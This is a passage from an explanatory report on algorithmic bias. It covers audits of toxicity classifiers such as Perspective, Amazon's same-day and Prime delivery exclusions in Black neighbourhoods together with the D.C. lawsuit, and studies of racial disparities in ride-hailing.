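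Dixon and colleagues also pointed out that the same biased score can have different effects on different sites. If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, the same people's comments may appear sooner than everyone else's.

### Dialect and faulty labels

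Adding harmless examples helps only if someone can tell which ones are harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect and is not rude there, a score of 95%, although neither sentence contains an identity term.

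Researchers trained their own classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by paid online workers. Among tweets the workers had not marked as offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets.

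Sap's team then asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets and showed some of them each tweet's probable dialect. Asked whether an African American English tweet could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 to 1, the workers who saw the dialect gave an average answer of 0.44, compared with 0.55 among those who saw only the text. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the experiment suggests that part of the problem came from labeling tweets without context.

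The evidence about Perspective is more mixed than the two example sentences imply. In December 2018, its toxicity scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in two collections of tweets that researchers had assembled to study abuse. In two more general collections, the correlations with the dialect or with Black authorship were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.06 and 0.04.

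### The 2024 audit of five services

By 2024, developers had known about both problems for years. Between March and August of that year, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and the moderation function of Google's Natural Language API, which also includes the sentiment function described in the previous section.

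They used four existing collections of labelled English text. Civil Comments contains long reader comments, and HateXplain contains short posts with explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or threats. For example, one ToxiGen sentence links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Each cell of the table gives the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts flagged), then the false negative rate (the share of hateful texts missed).

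| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

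Google's service flagged more than half of the harmless reader comments, while Perspective flagged 3.3% of them. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged almost no harmless texts but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. The figure of 33.2% for hateful ToxiGen texts missed by OpenAI's service is probably a misprint. The audit reports that the service was 70.3% accurate on ToxiGen, and since half the texts were hateful, this implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

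The differences between groups were larger still. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless examples about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of these 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. A website that relied on it could hardly have separated attacks on Jewish people from ordinary conversation about them. The services were generally most accurate on text about women, and less accurate on text about Jewish, disabled and LGBTQIA+ people.

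The auditors chose the threshold, which affects every number in the table, so they also calculated the AUC, the probability that a service gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Many of the hateful texts it missed had thus scored higher than the harmless ones but below the threshold, and a customer who lowered the threshold would have caught more of them. Google's AUC was only 65%, so no threshold would have worked well on this collection.

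Perspective's good results on Civil Comments may also overstate its accuracy, because Jigsaw published that collection. Its AUC on it was 97%, close to the 97% to 99% in Jigsaw's documentation, but between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets. A language model generated much of ToxiGen's text, and when the auditors later read samples, they disagreed with its labels or were unsure about them more often than with those of the human-written posts. But most of the services also missed a lot of implicit hate in SBIC, which consists of real posts.

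### Swapping the identity terms

Error rates can differ between groups because the texts about one group are harder to judge. The second experiment avoided this problem with a substitution test. The auditors paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant groups, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They used 25,738 sentence pairs based on Jigsaw's templates and 9,190 based on HateXplain posts. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the marginalised version from that of the dominant one, so a negative result means the marginalised version scored higher.

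The average difference was −0.24 for "gay", compared with −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". A gap of 0.24 is large enough to change many moderation decisions. For example, if a comment scored 0.50 with "straight", it would score 0.74 with "gay", and a site that blocks comments scoring above 0.7 would block only the version with "gay". A single result for LGBTQIA+ people as a whole would have hidden much of this gap, which is a reason to report results for individual terms.

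Some groups fared worse than their counterparts, while others fared better. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, but "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, less than the 0.33 for "Being White is fun". Terms for Latino people also usually scored lower than terms for white people. OpenAI's service showed the smallest differences overall. Amazon's showed the largest, against Muslim and Jewish terms in harmless sentences. The gap disappeared in hateful sentences, probably because the rest of the sentence had already pushed the score close to its maximum.

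Some of the pairs were poor matches. The auditors replaced "Arabic" with "Christian", although one is a language and the other a religion, and "latinos" with "white men", which adds a gender. It also remains unclear why Google's service did badly on texts about Muslims in the first experiment when the word "Muslim" did not raise its scores much in the second. The auditors suggest that related words, such as "Islam", might be responsible.

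### Attributing a score to single words

The third experiment looked for the words behind the mistakes, using a method called SHAP. It rests on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each one contributed. Here the words are the team and the filter's score is the winnings. The tester hides words behind a mask, reveals them in different orders and records how much the score rises or falls as each one appears. A word's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders:

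φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of words, S is a set of words already visible, f is the score, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out word i.

A hypothetical filter scores the text "gay neighbours" at 0.1 when both words are hidden, 0.5 when only "gay" is visible, 0.1 when only "neighbours" is visible and 0.6 when both are visible. Revealing "gay" adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its value is the average, 0.45. Revealing "neighbours" adds 0 if it is revealed first and 0.1 if it is revealed second, so its value is 0.05. The two values add up to 0.5, the entire rise from 0.1 to 0.6.

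The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires many queries. A text of 20 words has more than a million possible sets of visible words, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of these sets. Hartmann and colleagues applied the method only to the texts in ToxiGen and HateXplain that the services had misclassified. That still took over a million queries, and two weeks of continuous requests for the two slowest services.

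The words that contributed most to false flags included "gay", "jews", "muslim" and "hindu". For Google's service, 26 of the 50 most influential words or word groups were identity terms. When the services missed hate speech, pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" had often lowered the score.

Two of the auditors then read 928 false flags and 1,086 misses and recorded a reason for each error. Neutral mentions of a group and plain descriptions of hateful events made up 53% of the reasons for Google's false flags and 22% for Perspective's. Other wrongly flagged texts condemned someone else's hate speech or used a slur that the group it targets has reclaimed. Dialect accounted for between 1% and 7%.

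This reading also showed that the labels were uncertain. The auditors thought the text was hateful in 13% of Perspective's supposed false flags, and they could not decide in another 11%. Their independent judgements agreed only moderately. A false positive rate of 42% on HateXplain therefore partly reflects disagreement about what counts as hate, but disagreement of that size could not explain Google's results on texts about Jewish people.

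### One cause of both errors

The audit suggests that over-moderation and under-moderation partly have the same cause. People who write abuse often name the group they are attacking. In the HateXplain posts that the auditors used for their substitution test, 85% of the sentences with an ordinary identity term had a hate label. A model trained on such text can reduce its errors by treating the identity term as evidence of hate.

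This shortcut raises the score of the harmless sentence "I am a gay man". It doesn't raise the score of the sentence about melanin, which names no group, so the filter may let that sentence through. Lowering the threshold to catch it would block more people who mention being gay, and raising the threshold to protect them would let more coded abuse through. To reduce both errors at once, the developer has to make the model rely less on whether a sentence names a group and more on what it says about the group.

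The same mechanism can explain why some groups get too little protection. The services often missed hate against Asian and Latino people, and terms for these groups tended to lower the score. The auditors think the training data contained few attacks on these groups, so the models never learned to connect the terms with hate.

Reliance on identity terms only partly explains why the services miss hate speech. Of the reasons the auditors recorded for missed hate, implicit wording made up 19% to 28%, depending on the service, and unfamiliar names for a group made up another 8% to 15%. Many of the other misses were hateful statements phrased as neutral descriptions.

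Of the five services, Perspective had the fewest false flags on neutral mentions but missed the most hate in ToxiGen. Jigsaw's remedy, training on many harmless examples, may have made it too lenient towards politely worded hate. Dixon's team had found no increase in missed abuse, but their toxic test sentences were blunt ones like "I hate all ___". Nobody outside Jigsaw can check whether the remedy caused the leniency, because the company has not published the full training data.

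### The closure of Perspective

The audit describes models as they were in 2024, and at least one of the five services, Jigsaw's Perspective, will shut down after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and a shift in its own mission. It offers customers no direct help with moving to another service.

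Researchers will also lose Perspective as a measuring tool. Of the 241 papers in the review by Hartmann and colleagues, 83 compared Perspective with other detectors and 50 used it to study online discussion. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to clean or prepare their training data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without giving each version a number that users could cite. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models by toxicity changed. An update may well have made the filter better, but it also meant that a website that kept the same threshold could end up flagging different comments.

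Language-model developers, including Google and DeepMind, used Perspective to remove toxic text before training. If the filter wrongly removes posts by gay or Black writers, the new model learns less about how they write. Developers then often used Perspective to score the finished model's output, and because those scores have the same bias, they are unlikely to reveal what the filter took out.

Outsiders could measure Perspective's biases but often could not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who its raters were. The review cites an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that the service misread German text as more toxic. Either result could come from the raters, their instructions or the choice of text, and nobody will be able to run new tests after Perspective closes. The review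 team has saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts and wants Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave to raters.

Perspective was not necessarily worse than its rivals. Jigsaw published its data, its methods and some of its failures, which gave critics more to examine. Google's cloud business, by contrast, tells customers of its moderation service, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

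### The filters that replace it

Customers who leave Perspective have several alternatives, but the review finds problems with each. Detoxify, a free downloadable model, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Its developers warn that it can rate swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but customers access it through a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can change the model under the same name, as Jigsaw did.

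Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that read a written policy along with the text they classify. A site can write a policy that allows reclaimed slurs, for example, which it cannot do with a filter that only returns a single toxicity score. The customer has more control but must also define hate speech, and a small change in the policy's wording may alter the results.

Newer models still seem to have some of the old problems. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) compared open and proprietary language-model moderators and found that they had difficulty with subtle hate speech and categories rare in their training data. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models often gave markedly different results for the same text. A website's rules may therefore change unintentionally when it switches supplier. Neither paper repeats the 2024 audit's comparison of error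 rates by group using the commercial services' current models.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined tweets in several languages. In each language, fully automated moderation would have either removed large amounts of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate speech. On average, 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group.

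Human reviewers can catch such mistakes, but there are too few of them. The researchers simulated moderation in six languages, using the best publicly available models and the numbers of moderators that platforms report for each language. On average, this moderation prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets. It meaningfully protected English, French and German speakers, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers effectively without moderation.

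## Amazon's fast delivery and the neighbourhoods left out

The sentiment and toxicity services gave wrong scores to harmless text, but a company can also give Black neighbourhoods worse delivery service when it is right about where its customers live. Amazon faced this complaint twice. In 2016 Bloomberg found that its free same-day delivery skipped mostly Black parts of six American cities. In 2022 the company stopped sending its own vans to two mostly Black ZIP codes (US postcodes) in Washington, D.C., and did not tell customers there who were paying for fast delivery.

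### Bloomberg's comparison of delivery areas with the census

In 2016, Amazon Prime members paid $99 a year for free shipping and other benefits. Same-day delivery was a new benefit for orders over $35. It started in 12 metropolitan areas in 2015 and had reached 27 by April 2016, according to *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury* (Darrow, 2016). Members already had free two-day shipping in every residential ZIP code in the continental United States.

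Bloomberg's investigation grew out of a story about Christmas shopping. In November 2015 the reporter Spencer Soper and the graphics artist David Ingold wanted to report how many people Amazon's new fast-delivery service could reach. Ingold, who had worked in Chicago, noticed that the service did not cover the city's South Side, where most residents are Black. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) describes what the two did next.

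The team first needed a list of the places served. Amazon's website let shoppers check one ZIP code at a time for same-day delivery, but the page's source code contained the full list, so the team copied it. For population data, they used the American Community Survey, in which the Census Bureau estimates how many people of each race live in every block group, an area smaller than a ZIP code. They then used mapping software to calculate how much of each block group lay inside Amazon's delivery boundary.

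The usual way to turn such overlaps into a rate is to assume that people are spread evenly within a block group. If rᵢ is the number of residents of one race in block group i, and cᵢ is the share of its area that the company serves, the share of that race with access is

access = (r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + rₙcₙ) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

This is a selection rate, so dividing one race's rate by another's gives an impact ratio.

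The census figures for a single block group are rough. Ingold showed one in Chicago with an estimated 687 Black residents and a margin of error of 389, so the true number could plausibly be from about 300 to 1,080. Many of these errors cancel out across hundreds of block groups, so the method is much more reliable for a whole city than for a few streets.

About 77.6 million people lived in ZIP codes with same-day delivery, according to GeekWire's summary of the results. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a ZIP code with the service. This impact ratio of roughly 0.5 is far below 0.8, the level long used as a warning sign in US hiring guidance. That guidance never applied to deliveries. In Chicago the service covered about 2.2 million people and left out about half a million on the South Side. In New York it covered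 all of Manhattan, Brooklyn and Staten Island, but not the Bronx or some mostly Black neighbourhoods in Queens.

Boston had the most striking gap. Amazon served the ZIP codes surrounding Roxbury but left out the three that make up the neighbourhood, which is near the centre of the city and was about 59% Black and 15% white. A Roxbury resident who had been a Prime member for three years complained to Bloomberg that people a 15-minute walk away got the service.

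### Amazon's explanation

Craig Berman, Amazon's vice president for global communications, told Bloomberg, "Demographics play no role in it. Zero." Boston magazine reprinted his remarks in *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury*. He called Roxbury an anomaly. Another spokesman said Amazon considered the distance to the nearest warehouse, local demand, the number of Prime members in an area, and whether a delivery company could work there until 9 p.m. every day, including Sundays. Amazon needed a delivery company because same-day parcels could not go through the postal system.

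Amazon also said that in each new city it would "start out small", in places with many Prime members, and expand from there. If a ZIP code had too few members to justify sending vans, Amazon said, service would follow when more people joined. Bloomberg reported no evidence that Amazon used race to decide where to deliver.

Distance is a poor explanation for Roxbury's exclusion. The area within a given distance of a warehouse is a full circle, so a single warehouse close enough to serve the neighbourhoods on every side of Roxbury was also close enough to serve Roxbury. Driving times don't exactly follow straight-line distance, and a city may have several warehouses, but neither is likely to produce a gap that matches one neighbourhood. The remaining possible explanations are the number of members, local demand and the delivery companies.

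### How a count of members can act as a proxy for race

A rule based on membership can separate neighbourhoods by race without using data on race. In an invented example, a city has 100,000 white and 100,000 Black households in ten ZIP codes of equal size. Because of differences in income, 30% of the white households and 20% of the Black households belong to a delivery scheme. The company offers same-day service in any ZIP code where at least 24% of households are members.

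If w is the share of households in a ZIP code that are white, the share that are members is

0.30w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.10w.

This reaches 0.24 when w is 0.40, so the company's rule selects the same ZIP codes as a rule to serve only those that are at least 40% white. The effect of the company's rule depends on how segregated the city is. The table compares a city in which every ZIP code is half white and half Black with one in which five ZIP codes are 90% white and five are 90% Black.

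| | Mixed city | Segregated city |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP codes served | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| White households with access | 100% | 90% |
| Black households with access | 100% | 10% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| White members without access | 0 of 30,000 | 3,000 of 30,000 |
| Black members without access | 0 of 20,000 | 18,000 of 20,000 |

Black households are two thirds as likely as white ones to be members, but in the segregated city they are only a ninth as likely to have access. The threshold turns a moderate difference between households into an almost complete separation between neighbourhoods. It also makes each household's access depend on whether its neighbours are members. The 18,000 Black members without access pay the same fee as everyone else, and most of them would get the service if they lived among white households.

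Real cities are more complicated than this one, and Amazon considered other factors too. Still, Consumerist's *In 6 Cities, Amazon Same-Day Delivery Available In More White ZIP Codes* (2016) gave a similar account of the six cities, where the areas with the most subscribers were probably the wealthiest, and the wealthiest areas tended to be the whitest.

A distance rule can have a similar effect if the warehouses are closer to white neighbourhoods than to Black ones, and the opposite effect if they are closer to Black neighbourhoods, so you have to look at a city's map to tell whether distance is neutral there. The Map Room's blog post *Amazon, Race, and Same-Day Delivery* criticises Amazon for having data on its customers and their distance from warehouses but never asking why the data looked as they did.

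Amazon's plan to extend same-day delivery to an area once more people there joined Prime was also partly circular. Same-day delivery is a reason to join, so people without it have less reason to do so, and the resulting low membership appears to justify leaving their area out. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?* (2016) compares the case with Google Fiber, a fast internet service that Google first offered only in neighbourhoods with enough demand. Critics accused both companies of redlining, which means denying certain neighbourhoods a service available elsewhere. Google later announced plans to connect some public housing projects.

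### What the map comparison can and cannot prove

The map comparison is strong evidence of unequal access. The list of ZIP codes came from Amazon's own website, so nobody had to guess where the service was available, and a ratio near 0.5 across a large city is too far from 1 for survey error to explain. The comparison is valid whether or not the company used a model to draw its boundary.

Soper and Ingold's analysis cannot establish why Amazon's fast delivery left out some neighbourhoods, because the company refused to tell them where its Prime members and warehouses were. With that data, they could have compared ZIP codes that had similar membership and were similar distances from a warehouse but differed in racial makeup. If Amazon served the white ZIP codes and left out the Black ones, its explanation that coverage depended on membership and distance would have been false. If it treated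 them alike, the results would have been consistent with that explanation, although Black residents would still have had less access.

Brueck (2016) notes in *Is Amazon Prime Too White?* that household incomes in some of the neighbourhoods left out were as high as, or higher than, those in places that Amazon served. Poverty alone therefore does not explain the pattern. But income is only a rough guide to Prime membership, so a prosperous area could still have few members.

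Without membership figures, Bloomberg also had to count residents instead of customers. Its ratio describes how likely a Black resident was to live in a served area, which may differ from the likelihood for a Black Prime member. The two are the same in the invented city because households of the same race join at the same rate everywhere. In a real city, Black members might be concentrated in the served areas, which would make the racial gap among paying customers smaller.

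The map also showed the service at only one moment. The service was still growing, and Amazon said it was adding ZIP codes rapidly. The map could not show whether an excluded area would be added soon or never, so the team wrote a program that fetched Amazon's list several times a day, compared it with the previous version and sent an email when anything changed.

### The expansion after publication

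Bloomberg published its analysis on 21 April 2016. On 26 April, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, about Roxbury. That afternoon, Boston's mayor, Martin Walsh, announced that Amazon would serve the whole city, about three hours after his office had said the company was sticking to its policy. By 6 May, as Knight Lab reported, Amazon had also promised same-day delivery to Chicago's South Side and the Bronx.

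These were only promises, and a spokesman gave no date for Roxbury beyond the "coming weeks". But they still weaken the case that the exclusions were necessary. Amazon said its local delivery company would serve Roxbury, so a carrier it already used could reach the area. Serving Roxbury may have lost money, and Amazon may have accepted the loss to end the bad publicity. But Prime had already cost Amazon billions of dollars, and the company was evidently willing to lose money to attract customers elsewhere.

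### The withdrawal of vans in Washington

Bloomberg's 2016 map had also shown a sharp line across Washington, with the southeast of the city outside the same-day delivery area. In the later case, Amazon took away a service that residents there already had.

In June 2022 Amazon stopped using its own branded vans in ZIP codes 20019 and 20020, which lie east of the Anacostia River in Wards 7 and 8. It relied instead on outside carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service. Amazon called this a delivery "exclusion". About 48,000 Prime members lived in the two ZIP codes and kept paying the full price, by then $139 a year or $14.99 a month.

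*Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, from the D.C. Office of the Attorney General, gives the share of Prime packages that arrived within two days of being ordered.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code 20019 | over 72% | 25% |
| ZIP code 20020 | over 72% | 24% |
| Whole city | lower than in 2023 | over 74% |

These figures are better evidence of a cause than Bloomberg's map, because they cover the same places before and after a known decision and include a comparison group. A problem that slowed deliveries everywhere, such as a shortage of drivers, would have lowered the citywide figure too. Instead it rose, while the figures for the two ZIP codes fell by at least 47 percentage points. The citywide figure presumably includes those two ZIP codes, so the rest of the city must have done better still.

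The exclusion was also much harder to detect from outside. In 2016 anyone could look up whether a ZIP code had same-day delivery, but in 2022 a member in Ward 7 saw only that their own packages were late and could not compare them with packages across the river. According to the attorney general's office, when members complained, Amazon's representatives told them that the delays were "never on purpose" or implied that they were isolated events. An individual customer can rarely discover a difference between groups, and the company's answers made it less likely that anyone would look for one.

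### Amazon's safety argument

Amazon did not dispute that it had changed its deliveries. According to the law firm Kelley Drye (2024), the company said it withdrew its vans after reports of carjackings and other crimes against its drivers, and that its "sole reason" was to protect them. It denied deceiving anyone. It also denied that its practices were "somehow discriminatory", in a statement quoted in Retail TouchPoints' *Washington, D.C. AG Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Prime Delivery*.

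Drivers faced real danger in the two wards, which had the most violent crime in the city. A company source told the Washington Examiner that drivers had been victims of carjackings and armed robberies there several times (*Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits*, 2024). The newspaper also reported that carjackings in the wards doubled in 2023. Amazon made its decision in June 2022, so the increase cannot have been a reason for it, though it may be a reason Amazon kept the exclusion in place.

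UPS drivers and postal workers continued to deliver in the two ZIP codes. The exclusion therefore shifted some of the risk to them, unless robbers were targeting Amazon's vans in particular, as the company's account suggests. Safety may justify the change of carrier, but it does not explain why Amazon kept the change secret, because the company could have kept its drivers away and still told members that their packages would be slower.

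Crime rates can stand in for race, much as membership can. In a segregated city, a rule that withdraws service from areas with more than a certain number of robberies may affect mostly Black neighbourhoods and hardly any others. Such a rule is easier to justify than one based on profit, since it protects people from violence. But it still burdens residents who committed no crime and who are themselves the most likely victims.

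### The lawsuit and the settlement

The attorney general, Brian Schwalb, sued Amazon on 4 December 2024. News reports, including the Associated Press story *Lawsuit* (Hadero, 2024), described the two areas as predominantly Black. The complaint, as quoted by MediaPost, calls them "historically underserved communities". The head of the office's civil rights section was one of the lawyers on the case, but the suit did not accuse Amazon of racial discrimination. It relied on the District's Consumer Protection Procedures Act, which bars companies from misleading customers or withholding important information from them.

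The office made two main allegations under that law. It alleged that Amazon had led people in the two ZIP codes to expect two-day shipping that they would often not get, and so kept existing members paying and persuaded others to join. It also alleged that when members complained about delays, Amazon deceived them about the cause.

This choice of law made the case easier to prove. The attorney general had to establish what Amazon promised, what it delivered and what it told its customers. He did not have to show that Amazon had considered race, or that a neutral policy had harmed Black residents more than others. The safety argument might have been a strong defence against a discrimination claim, but it was largely irrelevant here. Schwalb accepted that Amazon "has every right to make operational changes" but objected that it had made this one secretly.

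Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026, 16 months after the suit and almost four years after the decision. The settlement followed on 1 October 2026. According to the attorney general's announcement, which a local blogger reprinted (Prince Of Petworth (2026), in *DC AG*), Amazon will pay $8.25 million, with $7.25 million for refunds and $1 million for penalties. Affected residents are to get back nearly half of the membership fees they paid during the exclusion. Someone who paid $139 a year throughout would have paid about $530 and would get back roughly $260. But the refunds average only about $150 across 48,000 members, so many of them probably belonged for only part of that time or paid a reduced fee.

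The settlement also requires safeguards so that customers can make informed decisions about Prime if Amazon introduces exclusions again. The choice of law limited the result, because a company that announces an exclusion is no longer deceiving people about it. Amazon could apparently withdraw its vans from the same two ZIP codes again, provided that it told the members. They could then cancel and save the fee, but their packages would not arrive any sooner. The case also produced no ruling on whether an exclusion that falls mainly on Black residents is discriminatory.

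A suit of this kind would have done little for Roxbury in 2016. Amazon told anyone who entered a Roxbury ZIP code on its website that same-day delivery was not available, so it would have been hard to argue that the company had hidden the gap. Residents depended on journalists and politicians, who got a promise from Amazon within five days.

### Why the cases matter for machine learning

Nobody has shown that a learned model produced either exclusion. Commentators often treated the 2016 case as a story about algorithms, and the technology columnist Preston Gralla used it to argue that algorithms can be racist. But in its public statements Amazon listed business factors without saying whether software or managers weighed them. In describing the 2022 exclusion, the attorney general cited an internal decision to stop using the vans and did not mention a model. The two cases are therefore evidence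 about the data and objectives such a model would use, not about how any particular system behaves.

Companies that do choose service areas with a model are likely to give it similar inputs. Suppose a retailer trains a model to predict the profit from each ZIP code, using past orders, membership, distance and losses from theft. The retailer leaves out race, but in a segregated city these inputs carry much of the same information. The model may predict profits accurately and still lead to a map like Boston's. Removing one suspicious input would probably change little, because the others are correlated with it.

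The model's training data would also reflect earlier exclusions. Orders from 20019 and 20020 in 2023 came from people whose packages usually took more than two days, and some of them may have bought less or cancelled their membership as a result. A model trained on those orders would predict weak demand and could lead the retailer to continue the slow delivery that may have reduced it. To measure demand with fast delivery, the retailer would have to offer it there for a while.

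A company can check for this before launch more easily than Bloomberg could afterwards, because it already has its proposed map, its members' addresses and its warehouse locations, and the census data are free. It can calculate access by race for each city, look for gaps like Roxbury, and work out what it would cost to fill them. It can also require full coverage of each city instead of choosing areas by forecast profit. Consumerist reported a similar view from a Washington customer whom Bloomberg interviewed in 2016, who thought that a company bringing fast delivery to a city should make it available in every part of it.

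## Ride-hailing waits, cancellations and fares by neighbourhood

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft send cars almost everywhere in the cities where they operate, whereas Amazon's fast delivery left out some ZIP codes entirely. Unequal ride-hailing service therefore takes the form of longer waits, cancelled trips or higher fares. A passenger requests a car through a phone app, the company's software offers the trip to a nearby driver, and a pricing model sets the fare. Taxis charge by a fixed public tariff, but ride-hailing fares also change with supply and demand (*Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, 2024).

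Service can be unequal because of where drivers choose to work. If few drivers wait in a neighbourhood, everyone who requests a car there waits longer, whatever their race. Service can also be unequal because some drivers refuse or cancel trips after seeing the passenger's name, photograph or destination. The company then trains its models on data affected by both. Uber uses past demand to forecast where drivers will be needed and directs them accordingly. It also raises prices where requests outnumber cars, which it calls surge pricing, so fares may rise in areas that drivers avoid.

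### What drivers do when they see a name

For a 2016 working paper, Yanbo Ge, Christopher Knittel, Don MacKenzie and Stephen Zoepf ran a substitution test with real passengers in Seattle and Boston. According to the summary in Pandey and Caliskan's *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (2020), Black passengers in Seattle waited up to 35% longer, and drivers in Boston cancelled on passengers with African American-sounding names more than twice as often.

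*Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2020), the journal version, reports only the Boston experiment. Passengers took nearly 1,000 rides on set routes, choosing at random between an account with an African American-sounding name and one with a white-sounding name. Because the same people travelled under both kinds of name, differences in their manner or dress cannot explain the results.

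Uber drivers saw a passenger's name only after accepting a trip, and they were twice as likely to cancel when the name sounded African American. Lyft drivers saw the name before accepting, and it had no effect on their cancellations. But a Lyft driver who disliked a name could decline the trip without having to cancel it, so this result doesn't show that Lyft drivers were fairer. The extra cancellations on Uber did not make waits measurably longer, presumably because another car was usually close. Where cars are scarce, the same behaviour would make passengers wait longer.

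In *The Equalizer*, Brown (2019) compared ride-hailing with taxis in Los Angeles. In late 2017 she sent out 18 Asian, Black, Hispanic and white students, matched for age, clothing and passenger rating. Over nine weeks they hailed more than 1,700 cars from two places near a light rail line. The table shows how much worse the service was for Black passengers than for white ones.

| | Lyft | Uber | Taxis |
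|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wait | 1 min 4 s | 52 s | 10 min 30 s |
| Extra cancellations | 4 percentage points | 4 percentage points | 11 percentage points |

Taxi companies cancelled more than a quarter of Black passengers' trips and about 15% of white passengers' trips. Nearly 20% of taxi requests ended without a ride. This happened with four of the 1,271 ride-hailing requests, because the apps quickly found another driver when one cancelled.

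*Ridehail Revolution* (Brown, 2018), the dissertation behind the article, concludes that ride-hailing nearly eliminates racial differences in service. This is fair in minutes but slightly overstated as a proportion, since an extra 64 seconds is 19% of the average ride-hailing wait of 5.6 minutes. For taxis, the extra wait was 52%.

Brown found extra cancellations on Lyft, but the Boston experiment did not. Lyft drivers could see the photographs her passengers had uploaded, and a face may signal race more clearly than a name. But she was comparing different people, so unmeasured differences among the 18 students who took the rides could also have contributed.

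Neither experiment tested whether drivers avoid particular destinations, though Uber has given them ways to do so. In 2017, according to Pandey and Caliskan, Uber tried out a setting that let drivers filter out parts of a city. HRM Asia's *Is AI data causing wage discrimination for gig economy employees?* reports that Uber has more recently shown drivers the destination and the pay before they accept a trip. Drivers need this information to judge whether a trip is worth taking, but it also lets them turn down trips to a neighbourhood without knowing anything about the passenger.

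### Waits by neighbourhood

Studies of neighbourhoods have found less consistent differences. In Seattle, where Black passengers had waited longer in the experiment, the University of Washington (2016) announced that waits for an Uber were shorter in lower-income areas. Both findings can be true, because cars may be plentiful in a lower-income area even though some drivers turn down Black passengers. Those refusals would hardly change the area's average wait.

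Wang and Mu (2018), in *Spatial disparities of Uber accessibility*, studied waits in Atlanta for Uber's ordinary and premium services. After controlling for other neighbourhood characteristics, they found no significant link between waits and either race or wealth. Service was better where the population and road network were denser. According to Borowski, Soria and colleagues (2022), who reviewed earlier work in *Does ridesourcing respond to unplanned rail disruptions?*, the study used the app's estimated waits. These estimates reflect how far away the nearest cars are, so they can't be used to tell how drivers respond to a passenger's name.

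Controlling for density means comparing waits in equally dense neighbourhoods with different racial makeup, which is the right way to test whether race matters separately from density. But if a city's Black neighbourhoods are less dense than its white ones, their residents may wait longer for that reason, and the control removes that difference. Assessing whether residents have equal access therefore requires the uncontrolled figures as well.

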